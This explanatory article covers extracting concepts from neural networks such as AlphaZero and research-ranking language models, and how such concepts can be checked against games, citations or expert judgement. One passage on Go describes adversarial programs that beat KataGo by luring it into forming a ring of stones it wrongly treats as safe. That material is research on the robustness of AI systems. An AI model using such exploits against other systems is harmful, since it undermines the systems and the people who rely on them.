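# Checking research concepts extracted from AI models when no game simulator can verify them

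## What it means to extract a concept from a model and to check it

Concept extraction means finding a pattern that represents an idea among the numbers a trained neural network computes. It is part of interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Most of this work looks for ideas that people already have. Some researchers instead look for new ones, because a network that outperforms experts may have learned something they missed. In the best-known case, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023) extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned the game by playing against itself, and taught them to grandmasters.

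Researchers have since trained models to judge which scientific papers or ideas will prove valuable, and those models might also contain ideas worth learning. Anyone can check a chess concept by playing the game out, because the rules determine who won. There is no test as clear for the value of a research idea, and people disagree about what to use instead.

### Activations, concept vectors and probes

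A neural network processes its input in layers, and the numbers that each layer passes on are called its activations. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) studied a version of AlphaZero that receives the board and the last few moves as 7,616 numbers and passes them through 20 layers, each of which produces 16,384 activations. Language models work in a similar way, except that every layer produces a list of activations for each token (a word or piece of a word). Someone looking for a concept in a paragraph therefore has to choose which token's activations to read, or average over several tokens.

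A concept vector is a direction in these activations that researchers take to represent one idea. It has one entry per activation. To score an input, researchers take the inner product of the concept vector and the input's activations, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. Suppose a layer had four activations and the concept vector were (0.5, −1, 0, 1). A paper P with activations (2, 0, 1, 3) would score 1 + 0 + 0 + 3 = 4. A paper Q with activations (1, 2, 4, 0) would score 0.5 − 2 + 0 + 0 = −1.5. On this measure, P has much more of the concept than Q. The method assumes that ideas correspond to directions, which Schut and colleagues call a strong assumption with a surprising amount of evidence behind it. It would miss an idea that the network stores in a more complicated form.

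Researchers define "concept" differently. McGrath and colleagues accept any rule, written down in advance, that turns a chess position into a number, such as 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. This definition suits ideas that already have a name. Schut and colleagues wanted to find ideas that don't have a name, and they define a concept as a "unit of knowledge", meaning information that helps with some task, with anything irrelevant removed.

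One way to find the vector is to train a probe, a small model that predicts a concept from the activations. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant, so its weights are themselves a concept vector. McGrath and colleagues deliberately kept their probes simple, because a powerful probe could compute the concept on its own, and its success would then be weak evidence about the network. They also ran the same probes on the raw board, to see what the network's processing had added, and trained others to predict random numbers. Because someone has to label the examples used to train a probe, probes are poorly suited to finding concepts nobody has thought of.

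Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder without labels. It is a separate network that converts the activations of the model being studied into a long list of features, nearly all zero, and then rebuilds the original activations from that list. It might turn 2,000 activations into 16,000 features and allow only 50 of them to be nonzero for any one input. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that this design reflects how a large collection of texts spans many concepts, but a single sentence contains very few. If training goes well, each feature has one meaning. Each feature also contributes a fixed direction to the rebuilt activations, and that direction can serve as a concept vector.

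The features come without names. Researchers commonly name a feature by showing a language model some texts on which the feature is high and some on which it is low, and asking what the high ones have in common. They then measure how well the proposed description predicts the feature on new texts. The name is a hypothesis, and it can be wrong even when the feature is useful.

Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are most useful when nobody can specify the wanted concept beforehand. A familiar concept can be unknown in this sense. A researcher may understand surprise well without knowing that surprise in a headline predicts clicks. A concept extracted from a model that estimates the value of research could easily be a familiar idea whose importance people had underrated.

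### The difference between an estimate and a result

AlphaZero's network outputs a number *v* for every position. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) defines *v* as an estimate of the game's expected outcome. When a training game ends, the rules give the actual outcome *z*: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win. Training then adjusts the network to shrink the squared gap (*z* − *v*)². So an engine evaluation, a chess program's estimate of the result to expect from a position, is a forecast of the outcome that the rules determine when the game ends.

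Such forecasts can be badly wrong. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) examined the Penrose position, a puzzle in which White can hold a draw by keeping the king on white squares. Before searching through possible continuations, AlphaZero wrongly estimated that White would win, and after searching it wrongly estimated that White would lose. When a copy of the program played practice games starting from puzzles of this type, without being given the solutions, its estimates for the position became correct.

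Chess therefore allows a self-play check, which plays a position out many times under the rules and compares the average result with the model's evaluation. A program still chooses the moves, so the average only approximates the result of perfect play. But the rules determine the score of every game without using the network's estimate.

### Models that rank research

A research-value model scores or ranks research ideas or papers by their predicted value. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents one example, Scientific Judge, built by further training existing language models. One of its test cases pairs two papers from July 2025. Paper A introduces Group Sequence Policy Optimization, an algorithm for training language models by trial and reward. Paper B introduces Self-Foveate, a method for generating varied training instructions from ordinary text. The model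 is given both papers' titles, abstracts and publication dates and asked which paper has more citations. It outputs several paragraphs of reasoning followed by the letter A, which matches the citation record.

The reasoning includes the claims that A's algorithm went into a major family of models and that training algorithms tend to outlast methods for preparing data. These claims are part of the model's output and may or may not describe the computation that led to the letter, so there is reason to look at the activations as well before treating the claims as the model's concepts.

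Tong and colleagues built 720,341 pairs of papers, matched by field and time. In each pair, the paper with clearly more citations was the right answer, and training gave a reward of 1 for choosing it and 0 otherwise. Citations are the outcome label here, meaning the recorded result that serves as the answer in training or testing. They play the same role as *z*, the record of who won, in AlphaZero's training, except that a citation count reflects how other researchers responded to a paper.

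Other models of this type judge ideas that need not be finished papers. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a model takes a research goal and two ideas for reaching it, and chooses the better idea. One example goal is to train an accurate image classifier when people have mislabelled some of the training pictures, and one of the ideas is to train two networks side by side, each filtering the data for the other. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) groups work on such judgements under the term "research taste" and identifies a common difficulty, the lack of clear signals for learning and evaluation.

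### Four claims about one concept

Suppose a research-value model ranks papers well and someone extracts a concept from it. What would show that the concept is real and useful?

In an invented example, researchers find a direction in a model's activations on which certain abstracts score very high. They read these abstracts and notice that each method removes something people used to adjust by hand, such as a schedule for slowing down training or a threshold for discarding bad data. They name the concept "the method removes a hand-tuned step". Someone who calls this concept real could mean any of four things.

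The weakest claim is that the concept is *encoded*, meaning that one can read it from the model's activations. To test this, the researchers could ask experts to identify which of several hundred new abstracts describe a method that removes a hand-tuned step, then check whether the concept score separates those abstracts from the rest. Even if it does, the direction might be responding to the word "automatic", or to a writing style common among people who build such methods. McGrath and colleagues raise the same problem for chess, where a successful probe may be detecting something that merely accompanies the concept.

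A concept is *driving* if changing it changes the model's rankings. An accurate concept score doesn't establish this, because a network can carry information that it never uses. In the four-number example, if the rest of the model computes a paper's value by copying the third activation and ignoring the others, paper P gets 1 and paper Q gets 4. Adding the concept vector (0.5, −1, 0, 1) to either paper's activations doesn't change the third one, so the ranking stays the same, however accurately the concept score picks out methods that remove a hand-tuned step. The concept is driving if the model instead adds the third activation to twice the fourth. P then gets 7 and Q gets 4, and subtracting the concept vector twice from P's activations lowers P's value to 3, which ranks it below Q.

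Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give the general form of this calculation. They multiply the change made to each activation by the output's sensitivity to that activation, add up the products, and average over inputs. The result, which they call the intervention attribution, approximates the effect of a small change. In the toy models, adding the concept vector once has an attribution of 0 in the first case and 2 in the second. They also point out that researchers usually discover features by observing which ones rise and fall with some behaviour, but then use them by intervening. Philosophers draw a related distinction. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's proposed criteria for saying that a system represents something, one of which requires the system to use the information in performing its task.

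A concept is *tracking* if it goes with real research value in the world outside the model. For removing a hand-tuned step to be tracking, papers that do so would have to turn out more valuable than otherwise comparable papers. The model's rankings cannot establish this, because the model learned them from an outcome label, which is not the same as value. Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as the citations it would be expected to collect over all future years, but they can count only citations to date, and they acknowledge that some papers with high potential receive few at first. Even the eventual total might be a poor measure of value. Methods that remove a hand-tuned step are convenient to adopt, so they could gather citations without leading to much valuable research. The concept would then be encoded and driving, and would help predict the label, but its link to value would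 remain unproven. Conversely, removing hand-tuned steps might be a mark of good research that a particular model encodes but does not use.

The remaining claim is that *people can learn the concept and use it*. Schut and colleagues build this into their notion of a concept, since they look for knowledge that one agent can transfer to another. The claim can be tested by measuring teachability, which is whether examples of the concept improve a student's choices on unseen cases more than random examples do. For the invented concept, one group of junior researchers could study pairs of abstracts that differ in whether the method removes a hand-tuned step, while another group studies random pairs. Both groups would then choose between papers they had not seen. If their choices are scored against the model's own ranking, a better score means that they have become better at predicting the model.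 Testing whether they have become better judges of research requires an answer key that doesn't come from the model.

### What might take the place of the game

Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because its ground truth is much easier to validate than claims at the frontiers of science or medicine. For research, people have tried several substitutes for such a ground truth. *rTaste* (2026), a study of judgement in AI research agents, describes work that relies on expert preferences, later literature and the outcomes of experiments.

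Some hold that no available substitute for a game simulator is adequate, because research outcomes are too few, arrive too late and are too disputed. *Scientific Promise* (2026), a philosophical study of which lines of research deserve pursuit, starts from an apparent dilemma close to this view, that nobody can know the outcomes of a line of research before pursuing it. Others hold that the record of past research is an adequate substitute, since one can check whether a concept picks out older work that later proved important. A third group would trust a concept when expert judgement, teaching experiments and other evidence agree. A fourth view is that small experiments can serve as a partial simulator. This applies mainly to AI research, where running two methods at small scale often takes few resources.

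## How chess concepts were checked against the game

Schut and colleagues released their study of AlphaZero as a preprint in 2023 and published a revised version in *PNAS*, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025). At some stages, the study checked claims through games played under the rules of chess. At others, including the test with grandmasters, it checked answers against AlphaZero's own choice of move.

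### Familiar concepts in AlphaZero

The study followed earlier work by McGrath and colleagues, who had looked for concepts that chess players already know. They took many of these from Stockfish 8, a chess engine with hand-written formulas for concepts such as king safety, mobility and threats, and wrote another 116 themselves. A formula can label any position, so they could train a probe for mobility on 100,000 positions and test it on 30,000 others without asking people to label them.

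AlphaZero had never seen a human game, but its activations encoded many of these concepts. The probes mostly did poorly on versions of the network from the first 32,000 training steps, and much better on later ones. McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluations from piece counts alone. After about 128,000 steps, the weights that worked best were close to the values beginners learn, in which a queen is worth about nine pawns.

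The researchers also had versions of AlphaZero play each other. The version from training step 32,000 won all 100 games against the version from step 16,000. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, studied these games before he saw the other results. He concluded that the weaker version had only a crude grasp of what the pieces are worth and lost material in complicated positions. The probes and the piece values also suggest that AlphaZero learned about material in this period. The game results showed that the later version was stronger, but the explanation for why came from Kramnik and the probes.

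A probe could recover Stockfish's "imbalance" score, which rates combinations of pieces, from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the last of its 20 layers. The score also had almost no weight in predicting AlphaZero's evaluations, so AlphaZero seems to encode imbalance without basing its evaluations on it. McGrath and colleagues caution that their methods show correlation and not causation, and they did not test whether changing the activations would change the evaluations.

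Human concepts seem to explain the later layers of such networks less well. McGrath and colleagues could not interpret most of the patterns they found there. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different network, which plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but in deeper layers accuracy fell to 50–65%. If a network has concepts that people lack, its later layers are a natural place to search for them.

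### Comparing good and bad lines of play

AlphaZero doesn't choose a move from its network's first impression alone. It searches through possible continuations, using the network to judge the positions it reaches, and so builds a tree of moves and replies. Schut and colleagues took the line of play that AlphaZero preferred and compared it with an inferior line from the same tree. They looked for a concept vector that scores higher along the preferred line, and wrote the problem as follows:

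minimise ‖*c*‖₁ subject to *c* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *c* · *z*ₜ⁻ for every *t* ≤ *T*

Here *c* is the concept vector, *z*ₜ⁺ stands for the network's activations after *t* moves of the preferred line, and *z*ₜ⁻ for the activations after *t* moves of the inferior one. *T* is the length of the lines. ‖*c*‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the vector's entries, ignoring their signs, and making it small forces most entries to zero. (The scores have to differ by some margin, since a vector of zeros would otherwise satisfy every condition.)

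Suppose a layer had three activations and each line lasted two moves. The preferred line gives (2, 1, 0) and then (3, 1, 1), and the inferior line gives (1, 1, 2) and then (1, 2, 1). The vector (1, 0, 0) scores 2 and 3 on the preferred line and 1 and 1 on the inferior line, so it meets both conditions. The vector (1, −1, 0) meets them too, but the absolute values of its entries sum to 2 instead of 1, so the method would favour (1, 0, 0). An AlphaZero layer has 16,384 activations, so a great many vectors meet the conditions.

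Schut and colleagues reversed the inequality for good plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece. They ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, because the choice between them might be arbitrary. They also added inferior lines that branch off from the preferred one at later moves, which gives more conditions to satisfy and makes an accidental fit less likely.

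The rules of chess determined which positions could follow a given position, but the method decided which line was better using AlphaZero's own estimates and the number of times its search visited each line. The calculation did not use game results. If AlphaZero had misjudged a position, the method could have extracted a concept from the mistake.

Schut and colleagues used game results to help choose the starting positions. They took two versions of AlphaZero whose strengths differed by 75 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. With that gap, the stronger version should score about 61% of the points in a match. The researchers kept positions from AlphaZero's games where the two versions preferred different moves, because those differences reflected something AlphaZero had learned late in training. However, the version that is stronger overall can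 still be wrong about a particular position.

To choose which layers to search, the researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through the network, did the same with positions from grandmaster games, and counted how many independent directions each set of activations covered. In layer 19, the count was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. In layer 23, which helps choose the move, it was 6,771 and 6,544. For the raw board, the human games had a slightly higher count, so greater variety in AlphaZero's positions doesn't seem to explain the gap. This is evidence that AlphaZero's games contain something extra, though an extra direction isn't necessarily a useful idea.

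### Filtering the candidates

Many of the resulting vectors represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so Schut and colleagues tested whether a weaker player could learn something from each one. They first looked for more positions where the vector scored higher along AlphaZero's preferred line than along an inferior one, and called these positions prototypes of the concept.

The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero. The researchers chose the latest version that picked the same move as the finished network on fewer than 20% of the prototypes, so that the student could play chess but did not yet choose most of these moves. They trained it to imitate the finished network on some of the prototypes, then measured how often the two agreed on the rest. They also trained other students to imitate the finished network on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

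The students that learned from prototypes improved much more than those that learned from random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student agreed with the finished network as often as a version of AlphaZero that had trained by self-play for a further 10,000 to 250,000 steps. However, the students that learned from prototypes also did better when tested on random positions. The prototypes seem to have been good training material in general, so only part of the improvement can be due to the concept.

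This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates, which Schut and colleagues attribute to the 20% requirement. The stage had a proper comparison group and tested the student on new positions. But it measured agreement with the finished network, so a student that learned one of AlphaZero's mistakes would have scored as well as one that learned something true. Matches between taught and untaught students would have shown whether the lessons made the taught students stronger.

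The other filter was for novelty. The researchers took the main directions in the activations that grandmaster games produce and tried to rebuild the concept vector from them. They did the same with the main directions from AlphaZero's own games and subtracted one error from the other:

novelty = min ‖*c* − Σ βᵢ*u*ᵢ‖² − min ‖*c* − Σ γᵢ*w*ᵢ‖²

The *u*ᵢ are directions from human games, the *w*ᵢ are directions from AlphaZero's games, and β and γ are the weights that minimize each error. A positive score means that the directions from AlphaZero's games fit the concept better than those from human games. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every number of directions they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the teachability filter and 17 or 18 would pass both filters.

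Chess was useful because it has a large record of expert play, but the filter still can't distinguish an idea that grandmasters don't know from one they know and rarely use. Schut and colleagues say that a concept can be new because of the positions where it applies, even if it resembles familiar ideas such as sacrificing material for a long-term advantage.

### Known puzzles and self-play

In their preprint, Schut and colleagues also tested whether concept vectors affect play. They used the Strategic Test Suite, which groups chess puzzles by theme and gives the best move for each. These solutions don't come from AlphaZero. The researchers amplified a concept by adding its vector to the network's activations, then looked at how this affected its moves. If the vector represents the theme and the network uses it, the network should find more of the published solutions.

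The test needs puzzles already sorted by theme, so it works only for concepts that have a name, as a probe does. Amplification can therefore support the extraction method, but it doesn't show that a particular new concept is good.

Schut and colleagues used self-play to screen the positions they planned to show to grandmasters. They kept only those where the average result matched AlphaZero's estimate.

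Suppose AlphaZero estimates a position at 0.60 for White, on a scale where a win is 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. If White wins 65 of 100 games from that position, draws 30 and loses 5, the average is 0.60 and the position is kept. If White instead wins 30, draws 50 and loses 20, the average is 0.10 and the position is discarded. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, because the average of 100 such games typically varies by only about 0.06.

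This stage used the rules of chess most directly. If AlphaZero rates a position as winning for White but White keeps failing to win, either the rating was wrong or AlphaZero can't carry out the plan. Either would make the position a bad puzzle. The check can catch errors like AlphaZero's misjudgement of the Penrose position if they show up in the games.

This check has two weaknesses. First, AlphaZero plays both sides, so if it overlooks White's best plan, it probably also overlooks that plan when defending as Black, and the average result will still agree with the estimate. Second, the check tests the value of the position, while solving a puzzle means finding the best move. If two moves are equally good, the average result can match the estimate even though the puzzle has two right answers.

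For positions with up to seven pieces, endgame tablebases are a better check than self-play. These databases give the exact result of every such position under perfect play by both sides. Programmers build them by working backwards from checkmates through all legal moves, so the results are not estimates. Programs like AlphaZero still make some mistakes in these endgames, and tablebases identify them with certainty.

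Schut and colleagues used tablebases to exclude positions, not to grade answers. This is reasonable when looking for new knowledge, because the right moves in the excluded positions are already on record. But it means that nobody has a perfect answer key for any of the puzzles.

### Teaching four grandmasters

The last test involved four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. In phase 1 they tried to solve the puzzles. In phase 2 they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. In phase 3 they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Puzzles were assigned to phases at random, and the players were not told which concept a puzzle belonged to.

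Schut and colleagues gave the scores as percentages in the preprint. The puzzle counts come from the *PNAS* version.

| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

(The *PNAS* version prints the last score as 7 of 15, but its stated gain of 6 percentage points and the preprint's 44% both fit 7 of 16.) Together the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. Every player improved, though the fourth solved only one more puzzle than before.

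The players tested 13 concepts between them. Scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. The average matches the table, but the standard error looks too small. With eight rises, two falls and a total gain of 11 puzzles, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least about 0.32. The gain could still be significant with an error of that size, but by a much smaller margin. A cruder test counts only the direction of each change. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two, in either direction, would happen about 11% of the time.

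The researchers call the human study "preliminary" and a proof of concept, and say that statistical conclusions would require a larger study.

One of the puzzles illustrates what the players had to learn. A grandmaster wanted to put White's bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first puts it on g5, which provokes Black into attacking it by moving a pawn to h6, and only then moves it back to e3. Several moves later, White can give up the queen, usually worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth about six. White stands better after this sacrifice because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed, but would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

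This player solved none of the concept's four puzzles before teaching and two of four afterwards. The concept has no precise name. Schut and colleagues describe it as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term goals, often by improving the placement of the pieces, but say this description may be incomplete. They also compared the concept's vector with those of known concepts and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. The grandmasters called the ideas clever and in some cases "not natural", which suggests they found them unfamiliar.

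*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a commentary on the chess site Lichess, argues that strong players often know an idea and notice it in a position, but reject it because they miss a critical move further on. A grandmaster surely knows that one can provoke a pawn move to create a weakness. But AlphaZero is far better at the calculation needed to see that a particular weakness will justify a queen sacrifice several moves later. If this is right, the players who missed the moves may have already had the concept but been unable to calculate far enough to apply it.

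Higher scores don't prove that the players learned the concepts, because they could have improved for other reasons. After seeing AlphaZero's solutions to 12 puzzles, a grandmaster might expect more strange answers and look harder for them. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think grandmasters are less susceptible because they already search for non-obvious ideas. The phase 3 puzzles may also have been easier by chance.

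A comparison group like the one in the earlier test with AI students would have helped. More world champions would be hard to recruit, but each of the four could have studied AlphaZero's solutions for half of the concepts and then taken new puzzles on all of them. A general taste for strange moves would raise scores on all the concepts, while learning should mainly raise scores on the ones the player had studied.

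### What counted as a correct answer

In all three phases, an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. This is reasonable because AlphaZero beat the best earlier engines, so a player who learns to predict its moves will usually be learning to play better moves. Someone who trains people to agree with a research-value model can't make the same argument until the model has some comparable record of success.

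Still, matching AlphaZero's move is different from finding the best move. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points and compared how the resulting networks played the Ruy Lopez, a common opening. Black has two replies that many players consider equally good, moving a knight to f6 or a pawn to a6. Two of the networks gave the knight move about 90% of the probability, and the other two gave the pawn move a similar share. A grandmaster who chose the knight move would match two of the networks and differ from the other two, without playing any better or worse.

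The example shows that "AlphaZero's move" can depend on chance in training, although it concerns the network's preferences before search, and Schut and colleagues did not choose their puzzles at random. Counting how often players agree with AlphaZero doesn't measure how much worse their alternative moves are, which is what matters for a puzzle.

One of the grandmasters disagreed with an answer, calling it "Practically definitely a wrong move", according to the preprint by Schut and colleagues. The grandmaster may have meant that the move is a bad choice in a real game, where a human has to find all the difficult follow-up moves with the clock running. If so, AlphaZero could be right about the position even if a human should play a different move. Schut and colleagues make the related point in the *PNAS* version that AlphaZero learned to play optimally, while human players also exploit an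 opponent's limited strength, time or energy.

In chess, one could resolve such a dispute by playing AlphaZero's move from the puzzle position in one set of games and the grandmaster's move in another, then comparing the average results. To test the practical claim, one could repeat the experiment with human players or weaker programs. The self-play check resembles the first experiment, but it doesn't include the grandmaster's move.

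### Evidence from Go

Computer Go shows why it matters whether a check uses an engine evaluation or the result of a game. In Go, players place stones and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. The adversary plays badly by ordinary standards, but it wins by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones that KataGo wrongly treats as safe until it is too late to save.

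The adversary won 973 of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo that searched 4,096 positions per move. After KataGo's developer added positions of this kind to its training, the same adversary won only 118 of 2,000 games against a version that played without searching ahead, and none of 400 against one that searched 600 positions. The researchers then trained their adversary further, and it won again. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new adversary using a larger ring still won 56% of its games against an updated KataGo that searched 65,536 positions per move.

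KataGo had clearly misjudged these positions, because the adversary captured the stones and won under the rules of Go. KataGo had not learned to avoid the trap despite playing an enormous number of training games against itself. The self-play check on AlphaZero's concepts has the same weakness. If AlphaZero had a similar blind spot, games between two copies of it might never reveal it, but an opponent looking for mistakes could.

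Go also provides better evidence than the chess study about whether people learn from superhuman programs. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. The researchers rated each move by comparing a Go program's estimate of the chance of winning after it with the estimate after the program's own choice. Players began to make clearly better moves once superhuman programs appeared. They also tried more moves that nobody had played before, and these moves became more strongly associated with good play.

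The timing suggests that the programs caused the improvement, but other things were changing too. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of how AI has affected elite players, describes a separate study by Shin and colleagues, in which Korean professionals who had no access to the new programs during military service did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. In another study covered by the review, Choi and colleagues found that move quality rose by a little over half a percentage point in the first year after a free program came out in 2017, and that the gain levelled off at about two points within two years. Younger players gained considerably more.

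Unlike the grandmaster experiment, these studies had a comparison group and used moves from real games over several years. But an AI program again judged the moves, so a player who copied a program's mistakes would score better if the judging program made the same ones. The studies also can't show whether any particular concept helped, since the players had the whole program to learn from and could have memorised good openings. They make it more plausible that players can learn something from AlphaZero, but provide little evidence about the 13 concepts that the grandmasters tested.

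### Checks that chess still allows

An independent engine such as Stockfish could easily test the puzzles by rating AlphaZero's move and the grandmaster's natural alternative. Schut and colleagues claim that in one position AlphaZero found the only plan that keeps White's advantage, which is to withdraw the queen from an attack and regroup on the other side of the board. Another engine could check this claim directly, but the main text of the *PNAS* version reports no tests with another engine. The Lichess commentary also describes the pawn on h6 as turning the queen sacrifice from bad to good, but it doesn't name an engine or go through the full set of puzzles.

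The supplement to the *PNAS* version includes all the positions from the human experiment, so anyone could use an engine to check how many have a single best move and whether that move is AlphaZero's. Outsiders can't rescore the grandmasters, because Schut and colleagues withheld the players' individual answers for privacy. They also can't extract the same concepts again, because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary and could not be released.

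Other researchers have therefore worked with different programs. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) also compares good and bad lines, using Leela Chess Zero, an open-source version of AlphaZero, and trains a sparse autoencoder to find features that distinguish them. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) instead scores an explanation by how well its ideas separate favourable from unfavourable positions in continuations that were not used to produce it. An engine's evaluations determine which positions are favourable. The score tests whether an idea generalises. By design, it does not test whether the engine itself reasons that way, so an idea could score well without being encoded in the engine.

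Concepts can also be tested in a variant of chess. Lomasov and colleagues point out that Schut and colleagues examined only standard chess. The network that Lomasov and colleagues studied is rated 2750 in standard chess, the level of a top grandmaster, but plays closer to amateur level in Chess960, where the pieces on the back row start in a shuffled order. The rules are almost the same, so a deep idea about piece placement should carry over to Chess960 better than a habit that depends on familiar positions. Nobody appears to have tried this with the AlphaZero concepts.

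Schut and colleagues tested the four grandmasters on puzzles shortly after teaching them and report no later games, so the study does not show whether they became better players. A LessWrong summary, *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero*, nevertheless states that they "can improve their own play" by observing AlphaZero. Four players' tournament results would probably be too noisy to show the effect of three or four concepts. A more practical test would have the grandmasters play out new positions of the relevant type against opponents of equal strength, and compare their results with those of players who had studied other positions.

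Some of this work needed the game itself. Without rules that award wins, there would have been no match results to show which version of AlphaZero was stronger, and no average score to compare with an estimate. But a comparison group for the grandmasters, a delayed test and a larger number of students don't require a simulator, so anyone who teaches concepts from a research-value model could include all three.

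## Why a concept that drives a model's rankings may not track research value

After extracting a concept from a model that rates research value, researchers can change the model's activations or rewrite its input and see how the rankings change. These experiments can show that the concept drives the rankings, but they can't show whether it tracks research value, because they only measure the same model's scores. People who disagree about what could replace a game simulator as a check agree on this limitation.

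### Features that predict citations

In *How Do LLMs Encode Scientific Quality?*, McCoubrey, Salatino and colleagues (2026) searched language models for features related to research quality. They collected 38,639 computer science papers, counted each paper's citations over five years, and kept the most cited and least cited quarters. They had Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, summarise each paper in three sentences. They then passed the activations from each summary through a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features and averaged each feature over the summary's tokens.

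Finally, they trained decision trees, which sort papers through a short series of tests, such as whether a certain feature is above some threshold. On new papers, the trees identified the right quarter 65% to 72% of the time, depending on the version of Gemma and the layer, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT, an older language model the researchers trained for the same task, reached 65%. The task included only the extremes, which makes it easier than ranking papers of middling success.

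The researchers tried three combinations of model and layer, with one tree for each. All three trees used a feature that the researchers labelled as academic surveys and reviews, and at least one feature for names, mainly of technologies. In one tree, a name feature responded to popular terms such as "big data" and "cloud computing". Five of the 15 features had no clear meaning.

This is good evidence that Gemma's activations encode concepts that predict citations. It doesn't show that any of these concepts drives how Gemma ranks papers, because Gemma was not ranking anything. The decision tree, a separate model, selected the features that helped it separate the two quarters. Gemma might not use any of them if asked which of two papers was better. McCoubrey and colleagues write that features for research methods indicate "an implicit understanding of the characteristics that define high-quality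 research", but they did not change any feature to see whether Gemma's judgements would change.

The study also doesn't show that the concepts track research value. Surveys are convenient to cite as background, so a survey can collect more citations than the discoveries it describes. Names of popular technologies help other researchers find a paper, which is how McCoubrey and colleagues explain the link between those names and citations. When they trained trees to predict two measures of a journal's standing, the most useful features changed. For one measure, the trees relied on topics such as mobile phone standards, computer vision and electricity grids. If the features reflected a general notion of quality, more of them would probably stay useful for predicting different measures.

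### Changing the activations

A simple way to test whether a concept drives a model's rankings is to check whether the concept's score predicts the model's rankings of papers that weren't used to find the concept. This test, called held-out prediction, guards against accidental fits but measures only correlation. For example, *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) compares ChatGPT's quality scores for abstracts with and without phrases that claim novelty. Abstracts with these phrases scored higher in all four subject panels of the REF, the United Kingdom's national research assessment. The phrases themselves may have raised the scores, or the work may have been original, as the phrases claimed, and scored higher for that reason.

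Researchers can go further by amplifying the concept, as Schut and colleagues did with AlphaZero, or removing it by subtracting just enough of the concept vector to bring the input's concept score to zero.

The earlier papers P and Q have activations (2, 0, 1, 3) and (1, 2, 4, 0). The model computes value as the third activation plus twice the fourth, so P gets 7 and Q gets 4. The concept vector is (0.5, −1, 0, 1), and its inner product with itself is 2.25. P's concept score is 4, so removing the concept means subtracting 4/2.25 ≈ 1.78 times the vector. This lowers P's fourth activation from 3 to 1.22 and its value to 3.44. Q's concept score is −1.5, so removing the concept adds 0.67 times the vector and raises Q's value to 5.33. With the concept removed from both papers, the model ranks Q above P.

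This test can go wrong in several ways. Adding any large enough vector will disturb a model, so researchers need to compare the result with edits that use random vectors of the same length. The concept's vector may also overlap with vectors for other ideas, so removing "the method removes a hand-tuned step" might also remove some of "the method is simple". The test can also miss a concept that matters, because if the model stores an idea in several places, removing one copy may not change the rankings.

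A method that needs less computation is to calculate how sensitive the model's output is to each part of the input. In *ForeCite*, Hull and Bihlo (2025) trained language models to predict how many citations a biomedical paper receives per month. The best model's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.826 with the actual rates. When they calculated sensitivities for a sample of papers, titles and abstracts had the most influence and the main text had little. Phrases such as "In this article we" lowered the prediction, while words such as "moreover" often raised it a little. This wording drives the predictions, at least for small changes to the input, but nobody would expect adding "moreover" to make a paper more valuable.

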